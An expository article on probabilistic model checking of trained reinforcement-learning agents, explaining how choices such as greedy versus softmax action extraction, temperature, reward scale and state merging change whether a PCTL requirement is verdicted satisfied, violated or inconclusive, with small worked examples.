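# How modelling choices change the verification verdict on a trained agent

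## From a trained network to a Markov model and a verdict

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to do something when chance affects its behaviour. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and states a requirement in a formal logic, and a program called a model checker works out whether the model meets the requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method from the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct, to its later use in network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and robots. Two general-purpose model checkers appear often in this literature, PRISM, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker develop, and Storm.

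More recently, researchers have applied the method to agents trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights of a neural network to increase that reward. The result is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how often the agent will crash. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm could compute this, but they work on Markov models, and a neural network is not one. So someone has to build a Markov model of the agent in its environment, which involves several choices that the network does not determine. Different choices can change the verdict from "satisfied" to "violated" for the same network.

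### A grid with four positions

Gross and Spieker (2024) use a small example in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. An agent moves among four positions, A, B, C and D, and in each it can choose UP, DOWN or NOP (do nothing). The moves are unreliable, so UP from A leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. This kind of model is called a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each of those actions. Some states usually also have labels, such as "goal" or "collision", so that a requirement can refer to them.

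The MDP describes the world but not how the agent chooses its actions. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. In the example, the agent in state A picks UP with probability 0.3, DOWN with probability 0.7 and never NOP. With a fixed policy, every state has a single distribution over next states, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, called the induced chain.

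*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists action values, probabilities and control commands as possible outputs of a network. A network that outputs probabilities gives a stochastic policy directly. An action value, or Q-value, is a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a network's Q-values in A are 5 for DOWN, 4 for UP and 1 for NOP. The agent would usually go DOWN, the action with the highest value, but someone has to supply the rule for choosing an action, because the Q-values only estimate reward.

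Requirements on the agent are written as properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). If D is the goal, P≥0.9 [F D] means that the agent eventually reaches D with probability at least 0.9. F means "eventually", G "always" and U "until", and each can take a step limit, so F≤10 means "within ten steps". The until operator is useful for safety requirements such as P≥0.99 [¬collision U goal], which means that, with probability at least 0.99, the agent avoids collisions until it reaches the goal. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, points out that a reward function cannot enforce such a bound, because it can penalise collisions but only trades them off against progress.

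On an MDP, a probability bound has to hold for all possible policies, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains, whereas on an induced chain the same bound has to hold only for the policy that induced it. The probabilities can differ widely between policies. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The policy with the best chance of winning the game picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, while the policy that is best at picking cherries does so with probability 0.912. If the requirement is 0.9, computing the maximum over the MDP shows that some policy meets it, but an agent running the game-winning policy does not.

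### The pipeline, step by step

COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is the tool that most directly connects trained networks to Storm. Its procedure is a good reference point because it is so literal.

A person first writes the environment model, typically in PRISM's modelling language, as a set of variables and commands. Each command has a condition for when an action is available and probabilities for what the action does. One of Gross's environments is Frozen Lake, a 4×4 grid with four holes, where the agent moves in its intended direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips to one side or the other. All later results depend on this model, including the point at which it ends an episode. Gross checked six networks for a taxi that must carry passengers and refuel, and all six completed two jobs with probability 1 in a model that ended episodes there. When episodes ran to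 three jobs, four of the same networks still succeeded with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. Those two failed in states after the second job, which the first model did not cover.

Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC then feeds the state's variables to the network, takes the action it outputs, and adds the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The model therefore contains only states the agent can reach under its own policy, so the result is quite unlike an accuracy score. Two of Gross's taxi networks picked an optimal action in only 39% of the MDP's states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because they made their mistakes in states where they did no harm. In another run, the requirement was to finish both jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than four units of fuel. An edit to the weights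 raised the share of optimal choices from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0.

(In Gross's experiments a language model writes the network weights directly, without training. The checking half of the procedure is indifferent to where the weights came from. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of platelet inventories that shares the tool's name, applies it to a network trained in the ordinary way over 25,000 episodes.)

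The answers from the network then combine with the environment model into the induced chain. Write π(a | s) for the policy's probability of action a in state s, and Tr(s, a, s′) for the MDP's probability that action a leads from s to s′. The chain's probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

with the sum running over the available actions. In Gross and Spieker's example, the agent in A picks UP with probability 0.3 and UP leads to B with probability 0.2, so this action contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. DOWN contributes nothing to this entry and NOP has weight zero, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.06. The entry for A to C starts with 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from UP and adds 0.7 times whatever chance DOWN has of ending in C. For a deterministic policy the sum has one term, and the chain simply copies the MDP's row for the chosen action.

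The formula assumes that the policy depends only on the current state and that states and actions are discrete. Gross and Spieker state both as limits of their method. The size of the network hardly matters, since the procedure only evaluates the network without analysing its internals, but the number of reachable states and transitions can grow too large to handle.

For an "eventually" property, the model checker then computes the probability x(s) of ever reaching the target from each state s. This is 1 in the target, 0 in states from which no path leads there, and everywhere else the average of x over the next states, weighted by the chain's probabilities, which gives one equation per state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes a robot on a 3×2 grid for which the action "east" succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the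 robot where it was. If the policy always picks "east" there, the probability of ever getting across satisfies x = 0.6 + 0.4x, so x = 1. The probability of getting across within two steps is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. A requirement of at least 0.9 therefore holds without a deadline but fails with a deadline of two steps.

The last step is to compare the probability with the threshold. In Gross's illustration, a policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.82 satisfies P≥0.8 [F goal] and violates P≥0.9 [F goal]. Checking the MDP as well as the chain is useful at this point because it shows whether any policy could meet the threshold. On Frozen Lake, Storm computes a maximum probability of 0.822 over all policies, so the slippery ice makes a requirement of 0.9 impossible to meet, however well the agent is trained.

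### Satisfied, violated, inconclusive

If the chain is exact and the arithmetic is accurate, the comparison has two possible outcomes. There is a third if the model is a simplification, as it usually has to be for realistic systems.

Fecher, Leucker and Wolf (2006) explain this for Markov chains in *Don’t Know in Probabilistic Systems*. They group concrete states together and label each transition between groups with an interval, from the lowest to the highest probability of that transition among the group's states. One of their groups contains two states. The chain moves into a neighbouring group with probability 1/4 from one state and never from the other, so the merged state carries the interval [0, 1/4]. The requirement "enter the neighbouring group on the next step with probability at most 0.3" is satisfied, because it holds for both states. "At least 0.3" is violated, because it fails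 for both. "At most 0.1" is inconclusive, because it holds for only one of the states and the merged model no longer distinguishes them. Fecher, Leucker and Wolf prove that satisfied and violated verdicts carry over to the original chain. An inconclusive verdict leaves open whether the original chain meets the requirement.

"Not proved" and "violated" need to be separate verdicts because many sound abstraction methods produce a bound on one side only. An abstraction is sound when its computed bound is guaranteed to hold for the original system. Suppose the requirement allows a crash probability of at most 0.10 and the method proves that the probability is at most 0.15. The true probability could be 0.14 or 0.02. Reporting a violation would require a lower bound above 0.10 or an exact calculation on the original system, and the method provides neither. An engineer who reads "not proved" as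 "violated" may discard a policy that meets the requirement.

The usual response is refinement, which means splitting the merged states into smaller groups and recomputing to see whether the bound is now tight enough to decide the matter. This often works, though *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) shows that refinement does not always tighten the bounds. Sometimes the bounds are loose because the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Volk and colleagues widen each probability of the die in their board game from exactly 1/6 to anything between 5/36 and 7/36, which makes the model an interval MDP, an MDP whose probabilities are known only up to an interval. With a fair die, the best policy wins with probability 0.631. With the interval die, the best achievable probability lies somewhere between 0.4315 and 0.7961, so the model cannot settle whether the players can win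 at least half the time. Settling it would take better estimates of the die's probabilities, for example from a few thousand rolls, rather than more splitting of states.

### The number behind the verdict

PRISM and Storm accept two kinds of question, and the difference between them matters a good deal when comparing models. A numerical query such as P=? [F error] returns a probability. A threshold property such as P>0.5 [F error] returns true or false. In both cases, according to PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics*, the tool by default evaluates the question from the model's initial state. (With several initial states, the query returns a range and the property has to hold from all of them.)

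Nearly every modelling choice changes the computed probability at least slightly, but the verdict changes only if the threshold lies between the old and new values. If a change in the model lowers a success probability from 0.822 to 0.812, a requirement of at least 0.8 is still met, but a requirement of at least 0.82 is not. Whether the verdicts agree or differ is therefore weak evidence of how much a modelling choice matters. The two probabilities are far more informative, so a paper that reports only verdicts omits the more useful result.

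The arithmetic can also change the verdict, even when the model stays the same. Storm's default precision is one in a million. When Volk and colleagues deliberately set it to 0.1, the computed chance of winning the board game dropped from 0.631 to 0.582, enough to fail a requirement of 0.6. Nobody would choose that setting in practice, but stricter settings don't rule out the problem. The most common algorithm, value iteration, improves its estimate in rounds and in its standard form stops when two successive rounds nearly agree. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) notes that the estimate may still be arbitrarily far from the true probability at that point, and that rounding errors alone can produce a wrong yes or no. Variants with guaranteed accuracy exist. Gross takes a simpler precaution and sets each threshold 0.0001 below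 the best attainable probability, so that a numerical error of up to 0.0001 does not make an optimal policy fail. That seems sensible for any requirement at the limit of what is attainable.

### Where the modeller has to choose

COOL-MC's procedure is one of many for verifying trained policies. Marzari and colleagues classify these methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they examine a single decision or follow the agent over many steps, and how strong their guarantees are. A single-decision method might check whether an agent with an obstacle straight ahead could ever pick "forward" when its sensor readings are slightly off. These methods are the most mature, but a policy that passes at every individual step can still fail over a long run as small errors compound. Checking an induced chain is a multi-step method, and such methods analyse the loop between policy and environment.

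According to their survey, most of these methods reason over abstractions of that loop, and they differ in how explicitly they model feedback, uncertainty and time. A guarantee from such a method applies to the abstraction, and whether it also holds for the agent depends on what the abstraction kept.

Two models built from the same network can disagree for reasons that have little to do with each other. They may describe different policies, in which case both verdicts can be correct. They may describe the same policy with one model looser than the other, in which case the looser one should come out inconclusive where the tighter one decides. Or one of the models may just be wrong about the agent or its surroundings. The disagreement enters at a handful of points:

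- The action rule decides whether the modelled agent always takes its highest-valued or most probable action (greedy extraction) or picks actions at random in some proportion to the network's outputs (softmax extraction is the usual form), and in the four-position grid the greedy rule alone would change the entry from A to B from 0.06 to 0.
- Merging states, or state aggregation, shrinks the model by treating several concrete states as one, which may preserve the verdict, loosen it or falsify it, depending on which states go together and what the merged state records about them.
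- Other agents need some behaviour in the model, and since an MDP has only one decision-maker, the modeller must either write the others in as part of the environment or move to a stochastic game, the richer model that Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker use when several players pursue goals of their own.
- Tool conventions settle whatever the modeller did not, such as what happens when the network's preferred action is unavailable in the current state.

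## Greedy and softmax extraction worked out on small models

Write z(s, a) for the number that a network outputs for action a in state s. Greedy extraction gives all the probability to the action with the largest output:

π(a | s) = 1 if z(s, a) is the largest output in s, and 0 otherwise

Softmax extraction gives every action a share:

π(a | s) = exp(z(s, a) / T) / Σₐ′ exp(z(s, a′) / T)

The sum runs over the actions available in s, and T is the temperature, a positive number. Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, write the same rule with β in place of 1/T, so a high β in their notation is a low temperature. As T falls towards zero, the probability gathers on the largest output, and as T grows, the choice approaches an even draw. (Two outputs that tie for the largest get equal shares under softmax, whereas greedy extraction needs a tie-breaking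 rule.)

At a fixed temperature T, softmax action probabilities depend only on the differences between outputs. With two actions whose outputs differ by d, the worse action has probability 1/(1 + exp(d/T)), which is 0.119 when d = 2T and 0.0003 when d = 8T. This probability is never exactly zero, which explains most of the disagreements between greedy and softmax extraction.

### What the outputs mean

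In policy-gradient methods, the softmax is part of the agent. These methods adjust the action probabilities directly. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, calls the softmax's inputs action preferences. If one action is always best in some state, training keeps raising its preference, and the other actions' probabilities shrink towards zero. During training the agent samples its actions from the softmax, and the objective is the reward it collects this way. Softmax extraction at temperature 1 therefore reproduces the policy that training optimised. Greedy extraction, or softmax at another temperature, gives a different policy from the same weights.

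Q-learning trains the network to estimate Q-values, and its update rule assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action from the next state on, so it does not require a softmax. Adding one afterwards means choosing a temperature, which according to the chapter is hard to do well without more knowledge of the true values than one usually has. Longer training does not make the softmax policy deterministic, because the estimates converge to true values that lie a finite distance apart. The softmax probabilities therefore converge to values strictly between 0 and 1, even where one action is clearly best.

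Q-values are also in units of reward. If an engineer doubles every reward, the task and the ranking of the actions stay the same, so the greedy policy does not change. But every gap between Q-values doubles, which has the same effect on a softmax chain as halving the temperature. A statement like "we extracted the Q-network's policy at temperature 1" is therefore close to meaningless without the reward scale. Preferences are not in units of reward. In REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, each update is the product of a step size, the collected reward and a gradient, so doubling the rewards and halving the step size leaves every update unchanged.

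In SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, the agent can sample from a softmax over Q-values while it learns, and the Q-values then estimate the rewards of that sampling agent. Asadi and Littman ran this on a two-state MDP at β = 16.55, and the estimates never settled. The corresponding planning equations have two solutions over a range of β, and the estimates moved back and forth between them. Stopping training at different moments could therefore produce different chains from the same environment and temperature. Mellowmax, the replacement they propose, leads to a softmax policy whose temperature varies from state to state, so no single T reproduces that agent.

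### A goal and a fatal action

Consider an agent with a single state and two actions. The safe action reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The fatal action causes immediate failure. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2, failure gives 0, and there is no discounting, so the correct Q-values are 2 for safe and 0 for fatal. We assume the network has learned these values exactly.

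Under greedy extraction the agent always picks the safe action, reaches the goal after ten steps on average, and fails with probability 0. Under softmax extraction it picks the fatal action with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(2/T)) at every step. The probability x of eventual failure satisfies x = p + 0.9(1 − p)x, since the agent either fails now or picks the safe action, stays put with probability 0.9 and faces the same choice again. Solving for x gives

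x = p / (p + 0.1(1 − p)) = 1 / (1 + 0.1 exp(2/T))

| Extraction | Fatal action, per step | Eventual failure | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Softmax, T = 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Softmax, T = 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.155 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.119 | 0.575 | violated | violated | violated |

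The row for T = 0.5 shows how small risks add up. The agent picks the fatal action less than 2% of the time, but it chooses 8.6 times on average before the episode ends, so it fails in more than 15% of episodes. The temperature has to be below about 0.44 to meet the limit of 0.1, and below about 0.22 to meet a limit of 0.001.

If the engineer raises the reward at the goal from 2 to 4, the failure probability at T = 1 drops from 0.575 to 0.155. The verdict for the limit of 0.5 changes from violated to satisfied, although the task is no easier and the agent ranks its actions in the same order. An ε-greedy agent, which takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the highest-valued one otherwise, does not have this problem. At ε = 0.1 it fails with probability 0.345, whatever the scale of the rewards.

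### The same agent on patrol

If the goal is removed, the safe action always leaves the agent where it is, and it patrols forever. With a reward of 0.02 for every safe step and a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-values are still 2 and 0.

The greedy agent never fails. The softmax agent survives k steps with probability (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows, so at every positive temperature it eventually fails with probability 1. The first failure comes after about 3,000 steps on average at T = 0.25, and after about 485 million at T = 0.1, which is over 15 years at one step per second. A correct calculation of P=? [F failure] gives 1 at both temperatures, so the greedy agent meets any limit below 1 on the probability of failure and the softmax agent violates it.

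When the task has a goal, the softmax agent's failure probability falls smoothly to the greedy value as the temperature T approaches zero. On the patrol task, it stays at 1 for every positive T and is 0 only under the greedy rule, so lowering the temperature does not make the two verdicts agree. With a deadline, the patrol failure probability does depend on temperature. Within 1,000 steps, the softmax agent fails with probability 0.285 at T = 0.25 and about 0.000002 at T = 0.1.

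### How far two policies can drift apart

The effect of the deadline is an instance of a general bound. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. Suppose two policies are within total variation distance e of each other in every state. Let two copies of the agent start in the same state, one following each policy. It is possible to correlate their random draws so that both pick the same action with probability at least 1 − e. If they do, the environment can use the same random outcome for both, and they land in the same next state. After k steps the copies are still together with probability at least (1 − e)^k. An event that depends only on the first k steps can come out differently only if the copies have separated, so its probabilities under the two policies differ by at most

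1 − (1 − e)^k

With e = 0.001 and k = 100 this is about 0.095.

In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context*, Bian and Abate (2017) prove this for Markov chains in general, including pairs whose states match only approximately. They note that the bound is tight and never more than k times e. The patrol reaches the bound exactly, because the greedy and softmax policies differ by exactly p and their k-step failure probabilities by exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. They also show that someone who sees one log of k steps and has to guess which of two equally likely chains produced it is right with probability at most one half plus half the bound. For e = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 0.548, only slightly better than chance, so a short log may not be enough to tell which action rule an agent uses.

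For greedy against softmax, e is easy to compute, since it is the largest total probability that softmax gives to the non-greedy actions in any one state. Using the largest value makes the bound weak in practice. One state with two nearly equal Q-values raises e to about 0.5, and the bound then exceeds 0.96 after five steps, even if the two actions have nearly the same effect.

For any e above zero, the bound is useless for an unbounded property, because 1 − (1 − e)^k tends to 1 as k grows. The patrol example shows that a better proof would not fix this. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) give a stronger example in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*. For any tolerance above zero, they construct three states that match one another to within that tolerance at every step, yet eventually reach the goal with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1.

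One repair comes from control theory. If the target is unreachable from the same states in both models, their probabilities of ever reaching it differ by at most e times the expected number of steps until a run reaches either the target or one of those states. In the first example at T = 0.5, the greedy agent needs ten steps on average to reach the goal, so the bound is 0.018 × 10 = 0.18, and the true difference is 0.155. The bound doesn't apply to the patrol example when the target is failure, because the softmax chain can fail from the patrol state and the greedy chain can't.

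The warning sign is therefore a transition that exists under only one of the two action rules, in a model where the agent has unlimited time to take it. Related work tries to detect such fragile models automatically. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) introduced the problem for the probabilistic bisimilarity distance, a standard measure of how differently two states behave, and shows that tiny changes in transition probabilities can make this distance jump from 0 to 1. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and Parker, 2026) characterises when jumps can happen and gives a polynomial-time algorithm to check for them, which takes little more computation than the distance itself. The check concerns distances between states, so it can give reason to suspect a model but does not decide a particular property.

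### When the greedy agent does worse

In the examples so far, softmax only added failures, which made it look like the cautious choice. In each example, the greedy policy already had the lowest failure probability of any policy in its MDP, so softmax could only match it or do worse. A modeller can check for this with one extra query, by comparing the greedy chain's failure probability with the MDP's minimum.

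Trained networks often fail the test because they were trained to maximise reward rather than the probability in the property. Suppose an agent chooses once between a fatal action and a safe one, and its network wrongly values them at 1 and 0. The greedy agent takes the fatal action with probability 1, and the softmax agent at T = 1 takes it with probability 0.731. A requirement that this probability be at most 0.8 is therefore violated under greedy extraction and satisfied under softmax.

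The difference between greedy and softmax extraction can be larger in a model with a loop. A robot moves between two cells, one on each side of a door that leads to the goal. In both cells, the network's value estimate is 1.0 for crossing to the other cell and 0.9 for going through the door. This small error makes the greedy robot cross back and forth forever, so it reaches the goal with probability 0. At T = 0.1, the softmax robot takes the door with probability 0.269 at each step and arrives after 3.7 steps on average. It reaches the goal with probability 1 at every positive temperature, so P≥0.9 [F goal] is violated for the greedy robot and satisfied for any softmax robot. The probability of reaching the goal within ten steps does depend on the temperature, and is 0.956 at T = 0.1 but below 0.001 at T = 0.01.

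Better training would fix this robot. Volk and colleagues note in their tutorial that when an agent can see the full state, some deterministic policy attains the highest possible probability of reaching a target, so the agent never has to randomise. This stops being true when different states look the same to the agent.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, prove it with two states that give the same observation. Each action pays R in one of the states and moves the agent to the other, where the same action pays −R and leaves it stuck. An agent that always picks the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. An agent that tosses a coin earns 0 on average. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the deterministic agent's total is −8 at best and the coin-tosser's is 0, and the gap grows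 without limit as R does. (An agent that could tell the states apart would earn 10.)

The textbook chapter has a similar example that translates directly into a reachability property. A corridor has three cells and a goal at the right-hand end. In the middle cell, "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right, and the agent cannot tell the cells apart. An agent that always goes right bounces between the first two cells, and one that always goes left never leaves the first, so both reach the goal with probability 0. Any fixed mixture of the two actions reaches it with probability 1. The best mixture goes right with probability about 0.59 and takes 11.6 steps on average. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 also reaches the goal with probability 1, but on average it needs more than 44 steps if it favours right and more than 82 if it favours left.

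Greedy extraction would reduce a well-trained corridor agent's success probability from 1 to 0. Some verification work excludes agents that choose actions at random by definition. A 2026 study of bridge maintenance, also called *COOL-MC*, defines the policy it checks as a function from each observation to a single action. In the corridor, only two policies fit that definition, and neither ever reaches the goal.

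Neither extraction is conservative for all properties. A sampling agent may fail even though the greedy chain passes, as in the patrol example, and a greedy agent may get stuck in front of a door even though the softmax chain passes. Gross and Spieker also found opposite verdicts on trained networks.

### Keeping every action

If neither chain is safe to rely on alone, one option is to compute the minimum and maximum probability of the property over the intermediate model that Gross and Spieker's method builds before extracting a chain. This model is an MDP that keeps every action to which the policy gives positive probability. In state A of their four-position grid, it contains UP and DOWN but not NOP.

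These two numbers bound the results of both extractions. The greedy action always has positive softmax probability, so it is in the MDP, and the model checker optimises over a set of policies that includes both the greedy policy and the softmax policy. The same bounds hold for softmax at any other temperature, and for an agent whose temperature changes during a run. They are the tightest possible without using the action probabilities, because for these properties some deterministic policy attains each bound, as Gross points out.

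The bracket is usually very wide. The exponential function is never zero, so softmax gives positive probability to every available action, and the MDP covers the whole reachable environment. (The zero for NOP in the grid could not have come from a softmax, except by rounding.) Even an untrained network would therefore give the same two numbers. In the goal example, on patrol and at the door, the bracket runs from 0 to 1 and is inconclusive for every threshold in between. This fits Gross and Spieker's measurements, in which the model of the stochastic policy had exactly as many states as the whole environment in all four comparisons, up to 40,960. They describe the whole-environment results as bounds that do not reflect how the policy actually performs.

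The bracket is still useful when even the maximum failure probability is acceptable, because then no action rule can break the requirement and the choice of extraction doesn't matter. It can also be informative if the deployed agent discards unlikely actions. Suppose the agent never takes an action whose softmax probability is below 0.01 and rescales the remaining probabilities. On patrol at T = 0.25, this removes the fatal action, and the maximum failure probability falls from 1 to 0. At T = 1, the fatal action is still available and the maximum remains 1.

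The real agent has to drop the unlikely actions too, though. If the modeller drops them only from the model, the k-step bound limits the error, with e equal to the largest probability dropped in any state. For the patrol at T = 0.25, the error is 0.285 over 1,000 steps and 1 over an unlimited time.

### Which rule to model

The case for greedy extraction rests largely on how people use trained controllers. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) say that people commonly train a stochastic policy and then deploy its deterministic version, with the noise switched off. They say that stochastic controllers typically fall short of the reliability, safety and traceability standards for cars, industrial plants and robots. They study continuous actions such as a steering angle, where noise is added to a deterministic command,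 and they treat the performance of the noisy policy and the performance of the deployed policy as separate quantities. Less noise during training brings the two closer together, but learning can become slow and get stuck.

Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, study two-player games in which only one player can move in each state. They prove that a greedy player, who always takes the action with the highest Q-value, is guaranteed a minimum expected reward against any opponent, provided the Q-function solves the game's equations. The proof does not cover an agent that samples from a softmax over the same values. They also show that if learning stops before it has explored the whole game, the outcome can be much worse than the Q-values indicate, so even a greedy agent still needs to be checked.

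For a policy-gradient agent that samples its actions, though, training evaluated the sampling policy itself. Replacing that policy with its most probable actions discards randomness that training may have needed, as in the corridor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that stochastic policies remain central in language modelling, preference learning and safety-sensitive exploration, because they represent uncertainty and allow controlled sampling. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) accordingly builds the chain from the full action distribution of a policy trained with a quantum version of REINFORCE. Greedy extraction is also more sensitive to retraining. If retraining slightly shifts two nearly equal Q-values so that their order reverses, the greedy action changes, while the softmax probabilities barely move.

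Each chain accurately models a different policy, so most of this disagreement goes away once we know which rule the deployed agent follows. If the patrol robot chooses actions greedily, the softmax chain's prediction of certain failure doesn't apply to it. If the robot samples its actions from the softmax distribution, the greedy chain's favourable verdict doesn't apply.

That answer seems right for a verdict on a deployed agent, but there are other reasons to check one. Someone who wants to know whether a robot will hurt anybody while it is still learning has to model the exploration rule, whatever rule the finished product uses. Others may want to use the softmax chain of a greedy agent as a stress test, since real motors and sensors are never perfectly reliable, but this reason is less convincing. Softmax errors favour actions with high Q-values and become rarer when the rewards are scaled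 up, whereas motor faults don't depend on Q-values or reward scale. It would be better to include the fault in the environment model with its own probability.

The deployment rule may also be unknown, or the operator may be able to change the temperature. The modeller then has to check the whole temperature range or fall back on the MDP with every action in it. Checking only the highest and lowest temperatures is enough in the goal example, because failure becomes steadily more likely as the temperature rises, but it can miss violations in other models. Suppose an agent chooses three times between the same two actions, with the same gap in Q-values each time, and fails only if it takes the higher-valued action twice and then the other one. If q is the probability of the higher-valued action, the agent fails with probability q²(1 − q). This is 0 under greedy choice (q = 1) and approaches 0.125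 at very high temperatures (q near 1/2), but it is 0.148 at q = 2/3. A requirement that the failure probability be at most 0.13 therefore holds at both ends of the range and fails in between.

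## When merging states preserves the verdict: the theorems

The models so far had only a few states, but realistic ones grow quickly. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) models an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The model has 93 states on a 3×3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10×10 grid and about ten million on a 100×100 grid. If the state includes a continuous quantity, such as the angle of a pendulum, there are infinitely many states and no model checker can list them. The modeller then has to merge states into groups, called blocks, and check a model whose states are the blocks.

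Merging states discards which state within a block the agent is in. Let P(s, C) be the chain's probability of moving from state s into block C, the sum of P(s, s′) over all states s′ in C. If x and y share a block but P(x, C) and P(y, C) differ, the probability of moving from that block to C depends on whether the agent is in x or in y, which often depends on where it was before. So the sequence of blocks that an agent visits is usually not a Markov chain, even though the sequence of states is. Kemeny and Snell studied the exceptions in 1960 under the name lumpability, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) recounts.

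### Averages, open choices and intervals

The simplest treatment is to average. Each state s in a block B gets a weight w(s), the weights in each block add up to 1, and the merged chain moves from B to C with probability

Σₛ w(s) · P(s, C)

with the sum running over the states in B. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) gives this formula for MDPs, following Li, Walsh and Littman. The weights can be equal, or they can be proportional to how often some policy visits each state. Averaging produces an ordinary Markov chain, so the model checker returns a single probability.

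The modeller can also leave open which state the agent is in. The merged model is then an MDP in which each choice in B corresponds to one way in which a member of B behaves, and the model checker computes the lowest and highest probability over all choices. These choices have nothing to do with the agent's own actions, which the policy has already settled. (If the agent's actions are open as well, the merged model becomes a stochastic game.)

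Alternatively, the modeller can label the transition from B to C with the range of P(s, C) over the states s in B, as Fecher and colleagues do. The merged model is then an interval MDP.

Schmidt and colleagues apply all three to the same small model. In one of its two-member blocks, the first member moves to a certain state with probability 0.1 and into a neighbouring block with probability 0.9, and the second always moves into the neighbouring block. With equal weights, the average probability of reaching the state is 0.05. The interval model assigns the interval [0, 0.1] to the state and [0.9, 1] to the neighbouring block. The open-choice model keeps both distributions, (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 1), as alternatives.

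### A safe state and a fatal state in one block

Suppose a block contains two states, x and y. From x the agent goes straight to the goal, and from y it goes straight to failure. Every run enters the block once.

| States the agent reaches | True failure probability | Average, equal weights | Average, 99% weight on x | Open choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | between 0 and 1 |
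| only y | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | between 0 and 1 |

If the requirement allows a failure probability of at most 0.1, the averaged model with equal weights violates it even for an agent that only reaches x and never fails. This error is on the safe side. Weights of 99% and 1% could come from recorded runs in which 99% of visits to the block were to x. With these weights, the averaged model has a failure probability of 0.01 and satisfies the requirement, even if the policy being checked only reaches y and fails every time.

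An engineer could easily make this mistake by recording the runs before the last round of training. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that weighting states by a policy's visits makes the abstraction depend on that policy. The weights in the example, which were correct for the old policy, are badly wrong for the new one.

The open-choice model gives an upper bound of 1 in both rows. This bound is sound, and it is exact for the agent that only reaches y, but it is useless for the agent that only reaches x because it would not prove any limit below 1. The interval model has the same bounds. Splitting the block into x and y would make all three models exact.

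Averaging can make a probability too low or too high on the same model, depending on which states are merged. In a counterexample by Schmidt and colleagues, the highest probability of reaching a target is 0.6. Merging two of the states with equal weights lowers it to 0.5. Adding a third state to the block raises it to 1, because the agent in the merged model can repeat one action until it succeeds.

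### Two rooms with different risks

A robot shuttles between two rooms, x and y. On each step it crashes with probability 0.1 from x and 0.3 from y, and otherwise it moves to the other room. Whichever room it starts in, it crashes within two steps with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37.

If we merge the two rooms into one block, the robot in the interval model crashes with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 on each step and otherwise stays in the block. This model leaves out the alternation between rooms, so in the best case the robot takes both steps from x, and in the worst case it takes both from y. The probability of a crash within two steps is therefore at least 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and at most 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The open-choice model has the same bounds.

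If the requirement allows a crash probability of at most 0.6, these bounds prove that the robot meets it. The robot also meets a limit of 0.4, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The robot violates a limit of 0.15, and the lower bound proves this.

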